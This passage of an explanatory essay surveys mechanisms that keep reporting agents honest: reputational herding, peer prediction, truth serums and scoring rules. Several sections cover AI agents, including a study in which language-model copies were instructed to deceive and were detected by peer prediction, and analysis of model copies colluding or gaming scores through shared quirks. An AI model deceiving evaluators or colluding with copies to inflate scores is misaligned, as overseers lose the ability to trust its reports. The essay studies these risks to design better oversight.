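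Often the listener can learn nothing from an expert's report. With two possible states and an average ability of 0.5, an informative equilibrium exists only if each state's prior probability is between 49.3% and 50.7%. If one state is more than twice as likely as the other, no expert can report credibly, however good its reputation.

The range is much narrower than with two signals because misreporting by agents with faint signals leads others to misreport. An agent with a faint signal of lateness still believes that the ship will be on time, so it reports "on time". Only agents with stronger signals then report "late". Being wrong after a strong signal damages a reputation more, so agents with somewhat stronger signals also switch to "on time".

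The limit of two messages depends on this form of signal, and Ottaviani and Sørensen construct another form that has an equilibrium with three messages. When uncertainty follows a bell curve, two messages are always possible, however confident everyone is beforehand. The limit still holds if the expert also cares about the quality of the planner's decision, as long as it cares enough about its reputation.

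### Agents that report in turn

This line of work began with a model of herding by Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in which two experts of unknown ability give recommendations one after the other. Able experts tend to receive the same signals, while less able ones receive unrelated noise. The second expert can therefore look able by agreeing with the first, and so can't report honestly. Scharfstein and Stein attribute this mainly to the correlation between able experts' signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen remove the correlation and still get herding, because each report changes the prior that the next expert faces.

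Suppose, using the numbers from the trucking example, that half of all ships are late and that agents whose alarms are right 70% of the time report publicly, one after another. The first agent is honest because 50% is within the range from 30% to 70%. If it reports an alarm, the probability of lateness rises to 70%, which puts the second agent at the limit of that range, still just willing to be honest. If the second agent also reports an alarm, the probability rises to 84%, and every later agent claims to have had an alarm whether or not it did.

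If the first two reports disagree, the probability returns to 50% and the process starts again. Eventually two in a row agree, and about 16% of the time they agree on the wrong answer. A hundred honest reports would have made the planner almost certain, but here only the first few add information, and the many that follow just look like confirmation.

Other economists had found that people who act in turn may copy earlier choices simply because those choices are evidence. If the agents could state exact probabilities, each report would pass on everything the agent had learned, and this herding would disappear. Herding caused by concern for reputation would remain. The agents can already send any message, but they send coarse ones because finer ones wouldn't be credible.

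### A laboratory test

This theory is hard to test on real forecasters because researchers rarely know what the forecasters privately believed. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) therefore tests it with coloured balls. Each ball has an outer shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. In an informative urn, every ball's shell matches its core. In an uninformative urn, half the shells are blue and half are orange, regardless of the cores' colours. The reporter sees the shell of one ball without knowing which urn it came from, and reports a colour. The evaluator sees the report and the core, and estimates the probability that the urn was informative. The reporter earns one euro times that probability.

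For simplicity, reporters could lie only about orange shells, the surprising ones. The experimenters varied how surprising orange was by changing the share of blue cores. When six in ten cores are blue, a reporter who sees an orange shell should put the probability of an orange core at 67%, and honesty is one of three equilibria. When eight in ten are blue, the core is probably blue even if the shell is orange, and the only equilibrium is always to report blue. Ninety-four people took part in the sessions with human evaluators, for 64 rounds each, half of them at each setting.

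Once reporters had experience, they chose the honest plan 49% of the time with six blue cores and 37% of the time with eight. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but both rates are surprising. With six blue cores, about half of the choices were dishonest, even though honesty was slightly the better strategy given how the evaluators behaved. With eight, more than a third were honest, even though lying raised the reporter's expected assessment by about 10 percentage points.

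The averages combine different types of people. About 41% of reporters mostly lied at both settings, 30% were mostly honest at both, and only 15% switched from honesty to lying as orange became more surprising. Meloso and colleagues suggest that an aversion to lying may explain the consistently honest group.

Evaluators ranked the combinations of report and core sensibly but misjudged the reporters. With eight blue cores, evaluators who saw a blue report followed by an orange core should have put the probability that the urn was informative at 44%, given how often reporters actually lied, but their average estimate was 30%. They behaved as if accurate reports were honest and inaccurate ones were lies. This mistake reduced the gain from lying, but not enough to make honesty the better strategy.

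In further sessions, the experimenters replaced the evaluators with a program that always assumed honesty. With six blue cores, honest plans became 17 percentage points more common. With eight, there was no clear change, as one would expect, since lying is the better strategy there whatever the evaluator believes. When the program instead started out agnostic and learned from experience, participants behaved as they had with human evaluators. So an evaluator's trust can support honesty when the outcome is uncertain enough, but that trust is hard to build among people who have already seen lies.

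This experiment is decent evidence that reputation alone doesn't secure honesty, and that it works least well when the prior is strong. It is weaker evidence for the exact equilibria, which matched only some participants' behavior. The reporters were people, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models would lie more or less in the same game.

### When a good reputation makes an agent less credible

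In *Professional advice*, a better reputation widens the range of priors at which an expert is credible when there are two states, but it doesn't always make the expert's messages more useful. In one numerical example, a few borderline decisions would benefit from the advice of an expert with a slightly lower reputation but not from that of the expert with the higher one. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) finds a stronger effect when the report influences whether anyone sees the outcome. For example, if an adviser talks an investor out of funding a start-up, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded.

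Suppose the planner asks about a new carrier that has a 40% chance of being reliable. The planner will try the carrier, and so learn whether it is reliable, only if the planner still puts that chance above 20% after hearing the advice. Each adviser is either strong, with signals that are right 90% of the time, or weak, with signals that are right 60% of the time. The planner thinks a famous adviser has a 2/3 chance of being strong and a newcomer has a 1/6 chance. Both advisers receive a favourable signal about the carrier.

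The famous adviser now believes there is a 73% chance that the carrier is reliable. If it says the carrier is reliable, the planner runs the trial, and the adviser's reputation, meaning the probability others assign to its being strong, will average 64%. If it says the carrier is unreliable, the planner puts the chance that the carrier is reliable at 14% and cancels the trial. The adviser's reputation is then 69%, because its report matches the general expectation and there is no trial result to contradict it. The adviser therefore advises against the carrier even though it thinks the carrier is probably reliable.

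The newcomer is less sure, at 55%, but its word isn't enough to stop the trial. Since the planner will find out either way, the newcomer expects a reputation of 15% if it is honest and 13% if it lies, so it tells the truth. Camara and Dupuis call this the "Guru Effect". It adds to the problem of self-fulfilling predictions in the previous section, because an agent with a lot of influence can also prevent its own claims from being checked.

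Experts can also avoid judgement by withholding information. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, models an adviser who can say "do it" or "do it if this condition holds". Only a competent adviser's condition helps, so giving one tests the adviser's competence. In one of his numerical cases, the adviser is initially thought competent with probability 25%. Simple advice leaves that probability unchanged, while conditional advice raises it to 37.5% if it works out and lowers it to about 6% if it doesn't.

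Rises and falls in reputation cancel out on average, so an adviser that values each change in proportion to its size states the condition, which makes the advice more accurate. An adviser that loses more from a fall than it gains from an equal rise may leave the condition out. It has said nothing false, and the advisee doesn't know there was a condition to ask about.

### Committing to a formula in advance

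An obvious reply is that the evaluator should score the reports instead of inferring ability. In the port example, where 20% of ships are late and the agent's alarm has gone off, the planner could announce that it will treat "alarm" as a forecast of 37% and "no alarm" as a forecast of 10%. Each report would then earn its quadratic score minus the score of a 20% forecast, as under Hanson's market scoring rule.

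| Answer and outcome | Inferred chance that the alarm is good | Score fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, ship late | 57% | +0.24 |
| Alarm, ship on time | 33% | −0.10 |
| No alarm, ship late | 33% | −0.18 |
| No alarm, ship on time | 57% | +0.03 |
| Expected after an alarm, if admitted | 42% | +0.03 |
| Expected after an alarm, if denied | 48% | −0.05 |

Under the fixed score, the agent reports the alarm, because a correct warning earns eight times as much as a correct "no alarm", which makes up for the greater risk of being wrong. By contrast, an evaluator that infers ability gives the same credit for every correct answer, because each kind of alarm is equally reliable whether or not the ship is late. Agents judged this way therefore prefer the answer that is usually correct.

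The planner's commitment to a formula removes the distortion only if the formula is a proper scoring rule. When the outcome is uncertain enough, Meloso and colleagues recommend explicit rewards for accuracy, such as ratings that leave the client no discretion. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari likewise advises evaluators to link their judgement to accuracy after the event. But a formula that gives one point for each correct answer would make the port agent deny its alarm, since "no alarm" is correct 63% of the time.

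The planner also has to stick to it. After the ship has arrived, the planner's best estimate of the agent's quality is still the one in the middle column, and the planner will be tempted to use it when choosing whom to consult next. Other agents may do the same if they can see the record of reports and outcomes. An agent that expects this cares about both columns. In the example, it stays honest if it values one point of score at least 0.85 times as much as the difference between being thought certainly poor and being thought certainly good. With finely graded signals, a stronger score would reduce the distortion but not eliminate it, as with the agent that belonged to a trucking firm.

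Another remedy Ottaviani and Sørensen mention is to pay the expert an amount that depends on the report and exactly offsets the gain from misreporting. For the port agent, this would be a bonus for saying "alarm" worth at least 6 percentage points of reputation, to make up for the reputation it loses by admitting an alarm, and at most 19, or agents would invent alarms. The planner has to know a great deal about the agents to set such a bonus, but a proper score on stated probabilities works even if the planner doesn't know how good their alarms are.

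### Experts beside impostors

Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, give a different reply, in which the evaluator commits to nothing. A judge hears two speakers, an expert who knows the state exactly and a quack who knows nothing, and must choose one. The speakers know which is which, but the judge doesn't and has only some rough knowledge of the state. Both speakers want only to be chosen.

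Suppose a ship's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 hours, and the planner has a reading accurate to within 5 hours. One agent says 28 hours and another says 21. If the reading is 18, the first agent must be the quack, but if it is 25, either claim could be true.

In the equilibrium that is best for the planner, the expert tells the truth and the quack names a delay at random, with the same frequencies as real delays. When both claims are possible, they are therefore equally likely to be true, so the planner loses nothing by choosing either. Hörner and Onuchic show that the planner can keep the expert honest by tending to choose the more extreme claim, here 28 hours. With these numbers, the planner picks the expert 85% of the time.

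A claim near 0 or 30 hours is less likely to fit the planner's reading, and the planner's preference for extreme claims makes up for this. If the planner instead tossed a coin whenever both claims were possible, a quack would always name a delay between 10 and 20 hours. This is the familiar incentive to report what is expected, and the proposed equilibrium would no longer hold. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model the reward is the evaluator's belief, so two equally credible experts with the same stakes must get the same reward, whereas a judge that has to choose one of them can treat them differently.

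Neither committing in advance nor a longer debate would improve the judge's chances of finding the expert. The expert also stays honest in several variations, including one in which it is imperfectly informed and the other speaker has a noisier version of its information. Only the quack's behaviour changes, and an undeserved reputation leads it to tell safer-sounding falsehoods. If the planner starts out 60% confident that the quack is the expert, the quack names delays between 5 and 25 hours and avoids the extremes.

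Hörner and Onuchic apply the model to people who compare answers from two chatbots, only one of which has access to the relevant source. The result depends on the judge favouring the less expected answer whenever both seem possible, but the judge is indifferent and so has no reason of its own to do this. The paper also cites evidence that human raters do nearly the opposite, rewarding answers that match their existing beliefs. The game has other equilibria, including babbling, and it assumes that exactly one speaker is better informed. The model shows that competition for selection can keep a well-informed agent honest, but whether real evaluators choose in the way this requires is an open empirical question.

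## The view that agents can be kept honest by comparing their reports

Many reports concern things that no evaluator will see. If a carrier promises the port agent a loading slot and then breaks the promise, only the two of them know. Other agents would pay to hear about it, but they can't check what they hear. *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism* (Jurca and Faltings, 2003) studies this problem for software agents that trade with strangers, and proposes comparing the agents' reports with one another.

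### Paying for reports that match

Agents have several reasons to withhold or misreport what they know about a trading partner. Any report helps competitors. Praise lowers the agent's own standing relative to the partner's and may attract rivals for a scarce service, while an invented complaint raises the agent's relative standing and may keep rivals away.

Jurca and Faltings introduce brokers that buy and sell reputation. Before dealing with a stranger, an agent buys the stranger's record from a broker. Afterwards, the agent can sell the broker a report of whether the stranger cooperated or cheated. The broker pays only if the next report about that stranger, from another agent, is the same. It waits for a later report because the agent could copy an earlier one. Payments are in a separate currency, and an agent that runs out of it loses access to the records.

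Suppose the stranger cooperates with a fixed probability p that nobody knows. It behaves the same way twice in a row with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half. If the next agent reports honestly, an honest report therefore earns the payment at least half the time, and a reversed report at most half the time.

The agent can also report whatever everybody expects. Suppose everybody knows that a carrier keeps 90% of its promises. An honest report then matches the next honest report 82% of the time and a reversed report matches it 18% of the time, but an agent that always reports a kept promise matches it 90% of the time. After a broken promise, the agent has a 10% chance of payment if it reports the breach and a 90% chance if it conceals it. Paying for plain agreement therefore rewards the expected answer, much as an evaluator that infers ability does.

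Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment based on later reports can keep agents honest if the partner's behaviour doesn't depend on its own past. Agents eventually learn how likely the partner is to behave well, and from then on their latest experience doesn't help them predict what the next agent will report. Jurca and Faltings' payment rule works in the long run only if each experience makes the same experience more likely than not next time, as when a carrier has good and bad spells.

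Comparing reports also works only if most of them are true. *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, a companion paper by Jurca and Faltings, calculates how lying distorts reputations. If 20% of agents always report the opposite of what they saw, a partner that cooperates 90% of the time ends up with a reputation of 74%, and one that cooperates 10% of the time gets 26%. If half the agents lie this way, every partner's reputation is 50%, so reputations no longer distinguish partners that cooperate from those that don't.

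### Peer prediction

An agent's experience can change how likely it thinks each report from a peer is, without changing which report it thinks is most likely. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser base their peer prediction method on this fact in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004).

In the original trucking example, the port agent and the weather agent each have an alarm that goes off for 35% of ships, with independent errors. When the port agent's alarm goes off, the chance that the weather agent's has also gone off rises from 35% to 46%. When the port agent's alarm stays silent, that chance falls to 29%. Both figures are below 50%, so under plain agreement the port agent would never report an alarm.

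Peer prediction treats the port agent's report of "alarm" as a forecast of a 46% chance that the weather agent will report an alarm, and "no alarm" as a forecast of a 29% chance. It then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule, using the weather agent's report as the outcome rather than the ship's arrival. If the weather agent is honest, the forecast for an honest report matches the port agent's real belief, so honesty gives the port agent the highest expected score. With the quadratic rule, a false report lowers its score by 0.03 points on average.

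Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give an example in which the payments are easy to follow. Alice hires a plumber whom she thinks 80% likely to be good. Good plumbers do good work 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. If the work is good, Bayes' rule tells her that another customer will also get good work with probability 87%. If it is bad, another customer will get bad work with probability 61%. The system pays her $1.54 for a positive report that matches another customer's and $2.62 for a matching negative one. If the other customer is honest, she can expect:

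| Alice's experience | If she reports good work | If she reports bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | 0.87 × 1.54 = $1.34 | 0.13 × 2.62 = $0.34 |
| Bad work | 0.39 × 1.54 = $0.60 | 0.61 × 2.62 = $1.60 |

Honesty is a dollar better in both cases, and these are the cheapest payments that achieve this.

In this example equal payments would also have kept Alice honest, since 61% is more than half. But suppose recommendations meant she started out 95% sure the plumber was good. After bad work, she would think another customer had only a 33% chance of getting bad work too, so equal payments would lead her to praise him. The system can correct this by paying between about 2.0 and 8.4 times as much for a matching complaint as for matching praise. If it pays $4 for the complaint and $1 for the praise, a dissatisfied Alice expects to earn $1.33 by telling the truth and $0.67 by praising him falsely,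 while a satisfied Alice expects $0.89 for the truth and $0.43 for a false complaint.

The system can also multiply all the payments. Multiplying them by ten would keep Alice honest unless someone offered her more than $10 to lie. No finite reward eliminated the trucking firm's agent's exaggeration, but larger payments work better here because Alice gives a yes-or-no report and can't exaggerate slightly. Larger payments can also compensate customers for inspecting the work. A customer who never inspects and always reports that the work was good expects $1.16, compared with $1.40 for one who inspects and tells the truth. If an inspection costs a dollar, the payments have to be more than four times as large.

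The operator doesn't have to fund these payments itself. An earlier version of the scheme (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) charges each payment to someone other than the customer whose report serves as the comparison, so the budget balances and nobody gains or loses by changing someone else's payment.

### Removing the need to know the prior

Setting Alice's payments requires knowing how common good plumbers are and how often good and bad plumbers do good work. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removes this requirement by asking each agent for its own answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. It therefore scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, even if only a minority gives it. A separate score rewards accurate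 predictions. The agents must share a prior, but the payments can be set without knowing what it is.

Suppose many agents have alarms like the port agent's. Those whose alarms went off predict that 46% of the alarms went off, and the others predict 29%.

| | Actual share of alarms | Average prediction | Score for "alarm" | Score for "no alarm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship will be late | 75% | 41% | +0.60 | −0.83 |
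| Ship will be on time | 25% | 32% | −0.26 | +0.12 |

An agent whose alarm went off thinks there is a 43% chance the ship will be late. It expects a score of 0.11 if it reports the alarm and −0.29 if it denies it, even though it expects most other agents to say "no alarm". An agent whose alarm did not go off expects a score of 0.05 if it tells the truth and −0.20 if it lies.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports a test of the method on people. Participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalised those who claimed to know invented items, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful. However, the original version needs many respondents, and its formula isn't easy to explain to them. Lehmann (2024), reviewing the many later mechanisms,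 suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) describes one such mechanism, called correlated agreement, which compares reports on several similar questions. An agent gains a point if its report matches the peer's report on the same question and loses a point if it matches the peer's report on a different question. After an alarm, the port agent gains 0.46 − 0.35 = 0.11 points on average by reporting it and loses 0.11 by denying it. The peer's reports on other ships replace the 35%, so nobody has to know that figure or predict anything.

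Under correlated agreement, an agent that ignores its signal and always gives the same answer earns nothing on average, because it matches the peer as often on a different question as on the same one. The older methods can reward such answers well.

### Uninformative and collusive equilibria

Under Alice's payments, each customer collects $1.54 every time if all customers always report good work, and $2.62 if they all always report bad work. Honest customers average $1.40. Both arrangements therefore pay more than honesty, and both are equilibria because no customer can gain by deviating alone. Jurca and Faltings show that when there are two possible answers and each report is compared with only one other, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to give the same answer every time, and for at least one of the two answers this pays more than honesty.

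They fix this by comparing each report with at least three others and paying nothing for unanimity. With four customers in the plumber example, a positive report earns about $6.29 if exactly two of the other three are positive, and a negative report earns about $12.37 if exactly two of the other three are negative. A lone dissenter gets a token amount, so if everybody always reports good work, each customer would do slightly better by disagreeing. Under these payments, honesty is the only equilibrium in which all customers follow the same fixed rule.

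Under these payments, customers can still earn more by colluding than by reporting honestly if they assign each other different roles. Suppose three of the four always report bad work and the fourth always reports good work. Each of the three collects $12.37 and the fourth gets the token amount, for an average of about $9.28, compared with $1.82 for honesty. No customer can gain by changing only its own report.

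Jurca and Faltings consider this kind of collusion harder to organise, because someone has to tell each customer which role to play. This is easier for agents that already exchange messages, and an owner with four accounts can assign the roles itself. Jurca and Faltings design further payments for cases in which some agents stay honest, but note that no scheme can prevent collusion if all the agents take part and can compensate each other.

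Correlated agreement makes constant reports unprofitable, but agents that all reverse their signals earn exactly as much as honest ones. An observer can't distinguish the two cases from the reports alone, but Feng and colleagues point out that also knowing which answer should be more common may be enough. If everyone knows that alarms are rarer than silence, a record with 65% alarms shows that the agents are reversing their signals.

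A different reply relies on the reputation of those who report. Jurca and Faltings (2004), in *Truthful Reputation Information in Electronic Markets without Independent Verification*, concede that paying for reports that match future ones is vulnerable to collusion, makes both honesty and lying equilibria, and works poorly when buyers sometimes lie for no reason. They instead compare the buyer's report with the seller's. A seller who admits failing to deliver gets a bad mark but no fine. If the seller claims to have delivered and the buyer denies it, the seller gets the bad mark and both lose a deposit.

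A truthful complaint costs the buyer money in the short run. But a buyer who keeps complaining truthfully convinces the seller that cheating without confessing is unprofitable, and Jurca and Faltings derive an upper limit on how often a rational seller will cheat this way. The approach requires buyers to deal with the same seller many times, so it would help an agent that uses one carrier every week more than one that rarely meets the same partner twice.

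### Peer prediction with language models

All these methods assume short answers from a fixed list. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) extends the idea to free text. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so it can make the predictions that earlier methods made using a known prior.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Each takes a turn as the source, whose answer the method scores, while another serves as the target. A further model, the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source earns

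log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The final score averages this over all pairs and all experts. A well-informed source can help the expert predict a less informed target, including the target's mistakes, because someone who can solve a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong. A source that knows less than the target can't help the expert predict it.

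If all the models share the same prior, honest answers and honest predictions form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. Another theorem allows the priors to differ if the models draw them independently from the same population and the differences are bounded. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. The number required by the bound depends on how far the models can disagree. For example, the bound requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts if seeing one answer can change the probability of another by at most a factor of 2.7, the priors differ by at most the same factor, there are four possible answers, and the designer tolerates a possible gain from lying of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

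In Qiu and colleagues' training experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered questions drawn from 37,079 items in 85 fields. One copy was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about sixty times smaller. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy without reference to the correct answers, and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

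Qiu and colleagues also tested whether peer prediction scores could distinguish an honest model from a copy told to deceive. Direct judging did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100 times. They suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the target's answer alone, but a weak one must rely on the source's answer, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction and lowers the source's score more.

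The results vary a great deal by model and subject. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participant. The correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. The average correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An operator would need some questions with known answers to find out whether a given expert works.

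This is good evidence that mutual predictability can reveal deception in some settings, but weaker evidence that agents trying to maximise the score will be honest. Most of the deceivers were following an instruction to deceive, and the training used pairs of answers collected beforehand, so no model could experiment with new ways of raising its score. Qiu and colleagues got similar results with one model that had learned to give misleading answers through ordinary training on human feedback, but it hadn't learned to exploit peer prediction either.

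### Agents that learn by trial and error

Equilibrium proofs usually assume that agents reason correctly about probabilities. Feng and colleagues study agents that instead learn from their payoffs. A learning algorithm has no regret if, in the long run, the agent couldn't have done better on average by sticking to a single strategy. The paper first shows that, for every mechanism that bases payments on a fixed number of recent reports, agents using certain no-regret algorithms never become truthful. The proof constructs a sequence of reports that two agents could agree on in advance, regardless of their signals, and that neither would regret.

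There is also a positive result for correlated agreement. Two agents repeatedly choose among four strategies: telling the truth, reversing the signal, always saying yes and always saying no. Each favours the strategy that would have earned the most so far. Always giving the same answer never builds up a lead, because whatever it gains in one round it loses in the next. The totals for truth and reversal always add up to zero, so one rises as the other falls. Once both agents favour truth, or both favour reversal, each makes that strategy more profitable for the other agent.

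The two agents therefore end up either both telling the truth or both reversing it, and the payments don't favour either outcome. An agent that starts out using "late" to mean "late" would probably settle on honesty, but the theorem doesn't account for that advantage because it treats the four strategies alike from the start.

The theorem's conditions are fairly strict. Feng and colleagues revised it after a reader found a problem in the 2022 version, and it now also requires that the chance of an agent trying anything but the leading strategy falls quickly enough as that strategy's lead grows. The signals must be yes or no, and both kinds of agreement must be more common than either kind of disagreement. The trucking example fails this last condition because both alarms go off for 16% of ships, while the port agent's goes off alone for 19%. Honesty is still an equilibrium there, but the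 theorem doesn't guarantee that learning agents will reach it. The simulations don't settle the matter either, because the code generated signals that also violate this condition.

### Agents with the same base model

Peer prediction works best if agents' reports agree only because the reports reflect the truth. Agents built on the same language model may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

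Under correlated agreement, the port agent and the weather agent each earn 0.08 points per ship on average when both are honest. Suppose they are replaced by two copies of the port agent that read the same data in the same way, so their alarms always go off together. Each copy is as accurate as the original and still reports what it believes, but each now earns 0.46 points per ship, nearly six times as much. A planner that chose agents by reputation would prefer the copies, even though the chance that a ship will be late is only 43% when both copies raise an alarm, compared with 69% when two independent agents do.

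Shared quirks can also make dishonesty more attractive. Suppose something irrelevant in a ship's file, such as its name, inclines both copies to say "late" for half of all ships. If both report this inclination instead of their alarms, they always agree on the same ship and agree half the time on different ships, so each earns 0.5 points without exchanging any messages to coordinate. A copy that does this while the other reports its alarm earns nothing, so honesty is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the one that earns the most points.

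Making honest reporting an equilibrium also protects less against dishonesty among copies of one model than among separate agents. An equilibrium only ensures that no agent gains by deviating alone, whereas training a shared model changes all the copies at once. If the copies earn more reward when they all report according to the shared quirk, training on their joint reward could lead them to do so.

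The closest evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who in several tests used copies of one model with different instructions as participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four copies, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored above them, evidently because the deceivers' answers helped predict one another, as true answers would. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies usually still scored higher, although results were mixed when there were three deceivers. Each copy also did better on average with that expert by answering honestly, given what the others did.

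Other tests used participants from different model families, or equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and found the same advantage for small experts. This makes it less likely that the method merely rewards similarity to an honest majority. But none of these experiments isolated the case where copies of a model honestly believe the same falsehood. The negative correlation in general knowledge is consistent with such shared errors, though Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that results are weaker outside science and mathematics because the models' priors differ more there.

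A designer can reduce the problem by drawing peers from different model families and giving them different data. Before the expert makes its first prediction, the designer could also show it the base model's usual answer. An agent that repeated this answer would then add nothing to the prediction, so it would earn nothing. This method removes only the shared errors that appear in the usual answer.

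### Reputation from later consensus

In *Trust via Reputation of Conviction*, Iyengar (2026) proposes judging AI agents by whether independent reviewers eventually agree with them. An agent takes a position on a claim and gives its reasons or evidence. The reviewers then consider the claim and what the agent added. The agent's "conviction" is the probability that its position matches their consensus. Iyengar prefers this to comparing the agent's position with the prior consensus, which would penalize an agent for discovering something new.

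An agent's reputation in a field is the average of (2C − 1) × w over its claims in that field, where C is the conviction. The weight w is the product of two certainties, one for the consensus before the agent spoke and one for the consensus afterwards. Each certainty is one minus the entropy of the consensus, so it is 1 if the consensus is certain and 0 if it is evenly split.

The formula has the same shape as the expected gain from an even-odds bet, so here too the agent's report doesn't show how confident it is. The agent also does best by taking the position the reviewers are more likely to adopt, whatever it believes. If the port agent is sure a ship will be late but thinks there is a 70% chance that the reviewers will reject its evidence, it does better by saying "on time".

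This differs from plain agreement because the agent's evidence can change the reviewers' minds. That helps honest agents if good evidence persuades reviewers more reliably than bad evidence does. Iyengar recognises the danger that an agent may be persuasive without being right, and distinguishes agents that convince only people who see just the agent's version from those that also convince people who can examine the original claim.

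The weights also give agents little reason to investigate the questions on which reviewers most need help. Suppose reviewers think a claim 20% likely, and an agent's evidence raises this to 90%. The weight is only 0.15. If reviewers think a claim 99% likely both before and after the agent's report, the weight is 0.84, so an agent can earn more than five times as much for confirming the obvious. The weight is also 0.84 when an agent moves reviewers from 1% to 99%, but it is zero when they start at 50%, however clearly the agent resolves the question. An evaluator that assigns the claims can stop agents from choosing only easy ones, but agents would still have little reason to investigate the uncertain ones they are given.

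Iyengar acknowledges that systematic errors can make a consensus differ from the truth, and that surveying many sources works only if they don't collude. Reviewers built on the same base model could agree almost unanimously on a shared mistake, and the formula would then give that mistake almost full weight. One version of the proposal weights reviewers by their own reputations, so those who shared the mistake would have more influence over the next verdict, even if no one tried to manipulate the vote. The paper contains no experiments and no proof that honesty is an equilibrium. For now, the case for honesty is weaker than it is for peer prediction, where proofs at least establish when an agent gains by telling the truth.

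## Whether a reward for acquiring knowledge is also a reward for sharing it

So far the port agent has received its alarm without spending any resources. In practice, an agent needs data fees, computing time or calls to another model to get information. A designer who rewards knowledge therefore has to make good signals worth acquiring, and then make sure that agents share them with each other.

### What a signal is worth under a proper score

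An agent that reports honestly under the quadratic score expects to score 1 − p(1 − p), where p is its belief. This expected score is lowest at a belief of 50%, where it equals 0.75, and rises to 1 at beliefs of 0% and 100%. Because the curve is convex, the average expected score over the beliefs a signal might lead to is never below the expected score at the prior belief. The difference is the signal's value to the agent.

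Suppose a ship is equally likely to be late or on time, and a signal is right 70% of the time. With the signal, the agent puts the chance of lateness at either 70% or 30%, and its expected score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79 in both cases. Without it, the expected score is 0.75. The agent therefore acquires the signal only if 0.04 times the scale of the reward exceeds what it must give up to get it. If one unit of score earns 100 points of reputation, the agent will give up at most 4 points. In the original example, where 20% of ships are late, the port agent's alarm adds even less, raising the expected score from 0.84 to 0.868.

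The designer often has only a limited amount of reputation or money to give out, so can't always strengthen the incentive by multiplying all the scores by ten. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) keep every score between 0 and 1 and look for the proper rule under which effort raises the expected score the most. For a single yes-or-no question, the agent's expected score under the best rule, plotted against its belief, is a V with its lowest point at the prior belief.

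Under such a rule, the port agent earns 1 point for a report above 20% if the ship is late, a quarter of a point for a report below 20% if the ship is on time, and nothing for a wrong report. Without a signal, it expects 0.2 points either way. After an alarm, it expects 0.43 points for reporting above 20% and 0.14 for reporting below. After silence, it expects 0.08 for reporting above and 0.23 for reporting below. On average it earns 0.30 points with the alarm, so the alarm is worth 0.10 points, more than three times its value under the quadratic score. The designer needs to know only that 20% of ships are late, not how good the alarm is.

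However, reports of 43% and 99% earn the same under this rule, so the agent has no reason to state its exact belief. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule solves this. With nine parts of the V-shaped rule and one part of the quadratic, the alarm is still worth 0.093, but the penalty for an inexact report is only a tenth of what it would be under the quadratic rule alone.

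For weak signals, the quadratic rule does much worse than the V-shaped one. If the prior is 50% and a signal is right 51% of the time, the signal adds 0.0001 to the expected score under the quadratic rule and 0.01 under the V-shaped one. This ratio grows without limit as the signal gets weaker. But a designer who doesn't know the prior can't place the tip of the V, and Li and colleagues show that the quadratic rule is then within a constant factor of the best available. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) looks for the rule that performs best against the least favourable signal in a known set, and finds that the quadratic rule is the best choice for a large family of cases.

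An agent can usually choose how much effort to make. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, whose study forms a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), consider an agent that has to predict the flip of a coin of unknown bias and can pay for any number of practice flips. The agent stops flipping at different points under different proper rules. If all biases were equally likely initially, the next flip after n flips is worth p(1 − p)/(n + 3)² under the quadratic score, where p is the agent's current estimate of the bias. At a price of 0.0001 per flip, the agent buys about 47 flips if its estimate is near 50%, but only about 27 if it is near 10%. Under the logarithmic score, the value of the next flip hardly depends on p, so the agent has relatively more reason to study rare events.

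*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains why a designer doesn't have to give up honesty to get more effort. For any scoring rule, the designer can work out what the agent's best report would earn at each belief, then write a new rule that gives the agent those same amounts for reporting the belief honestly. The new rule is proper and rewards effort exactly as much as the original.

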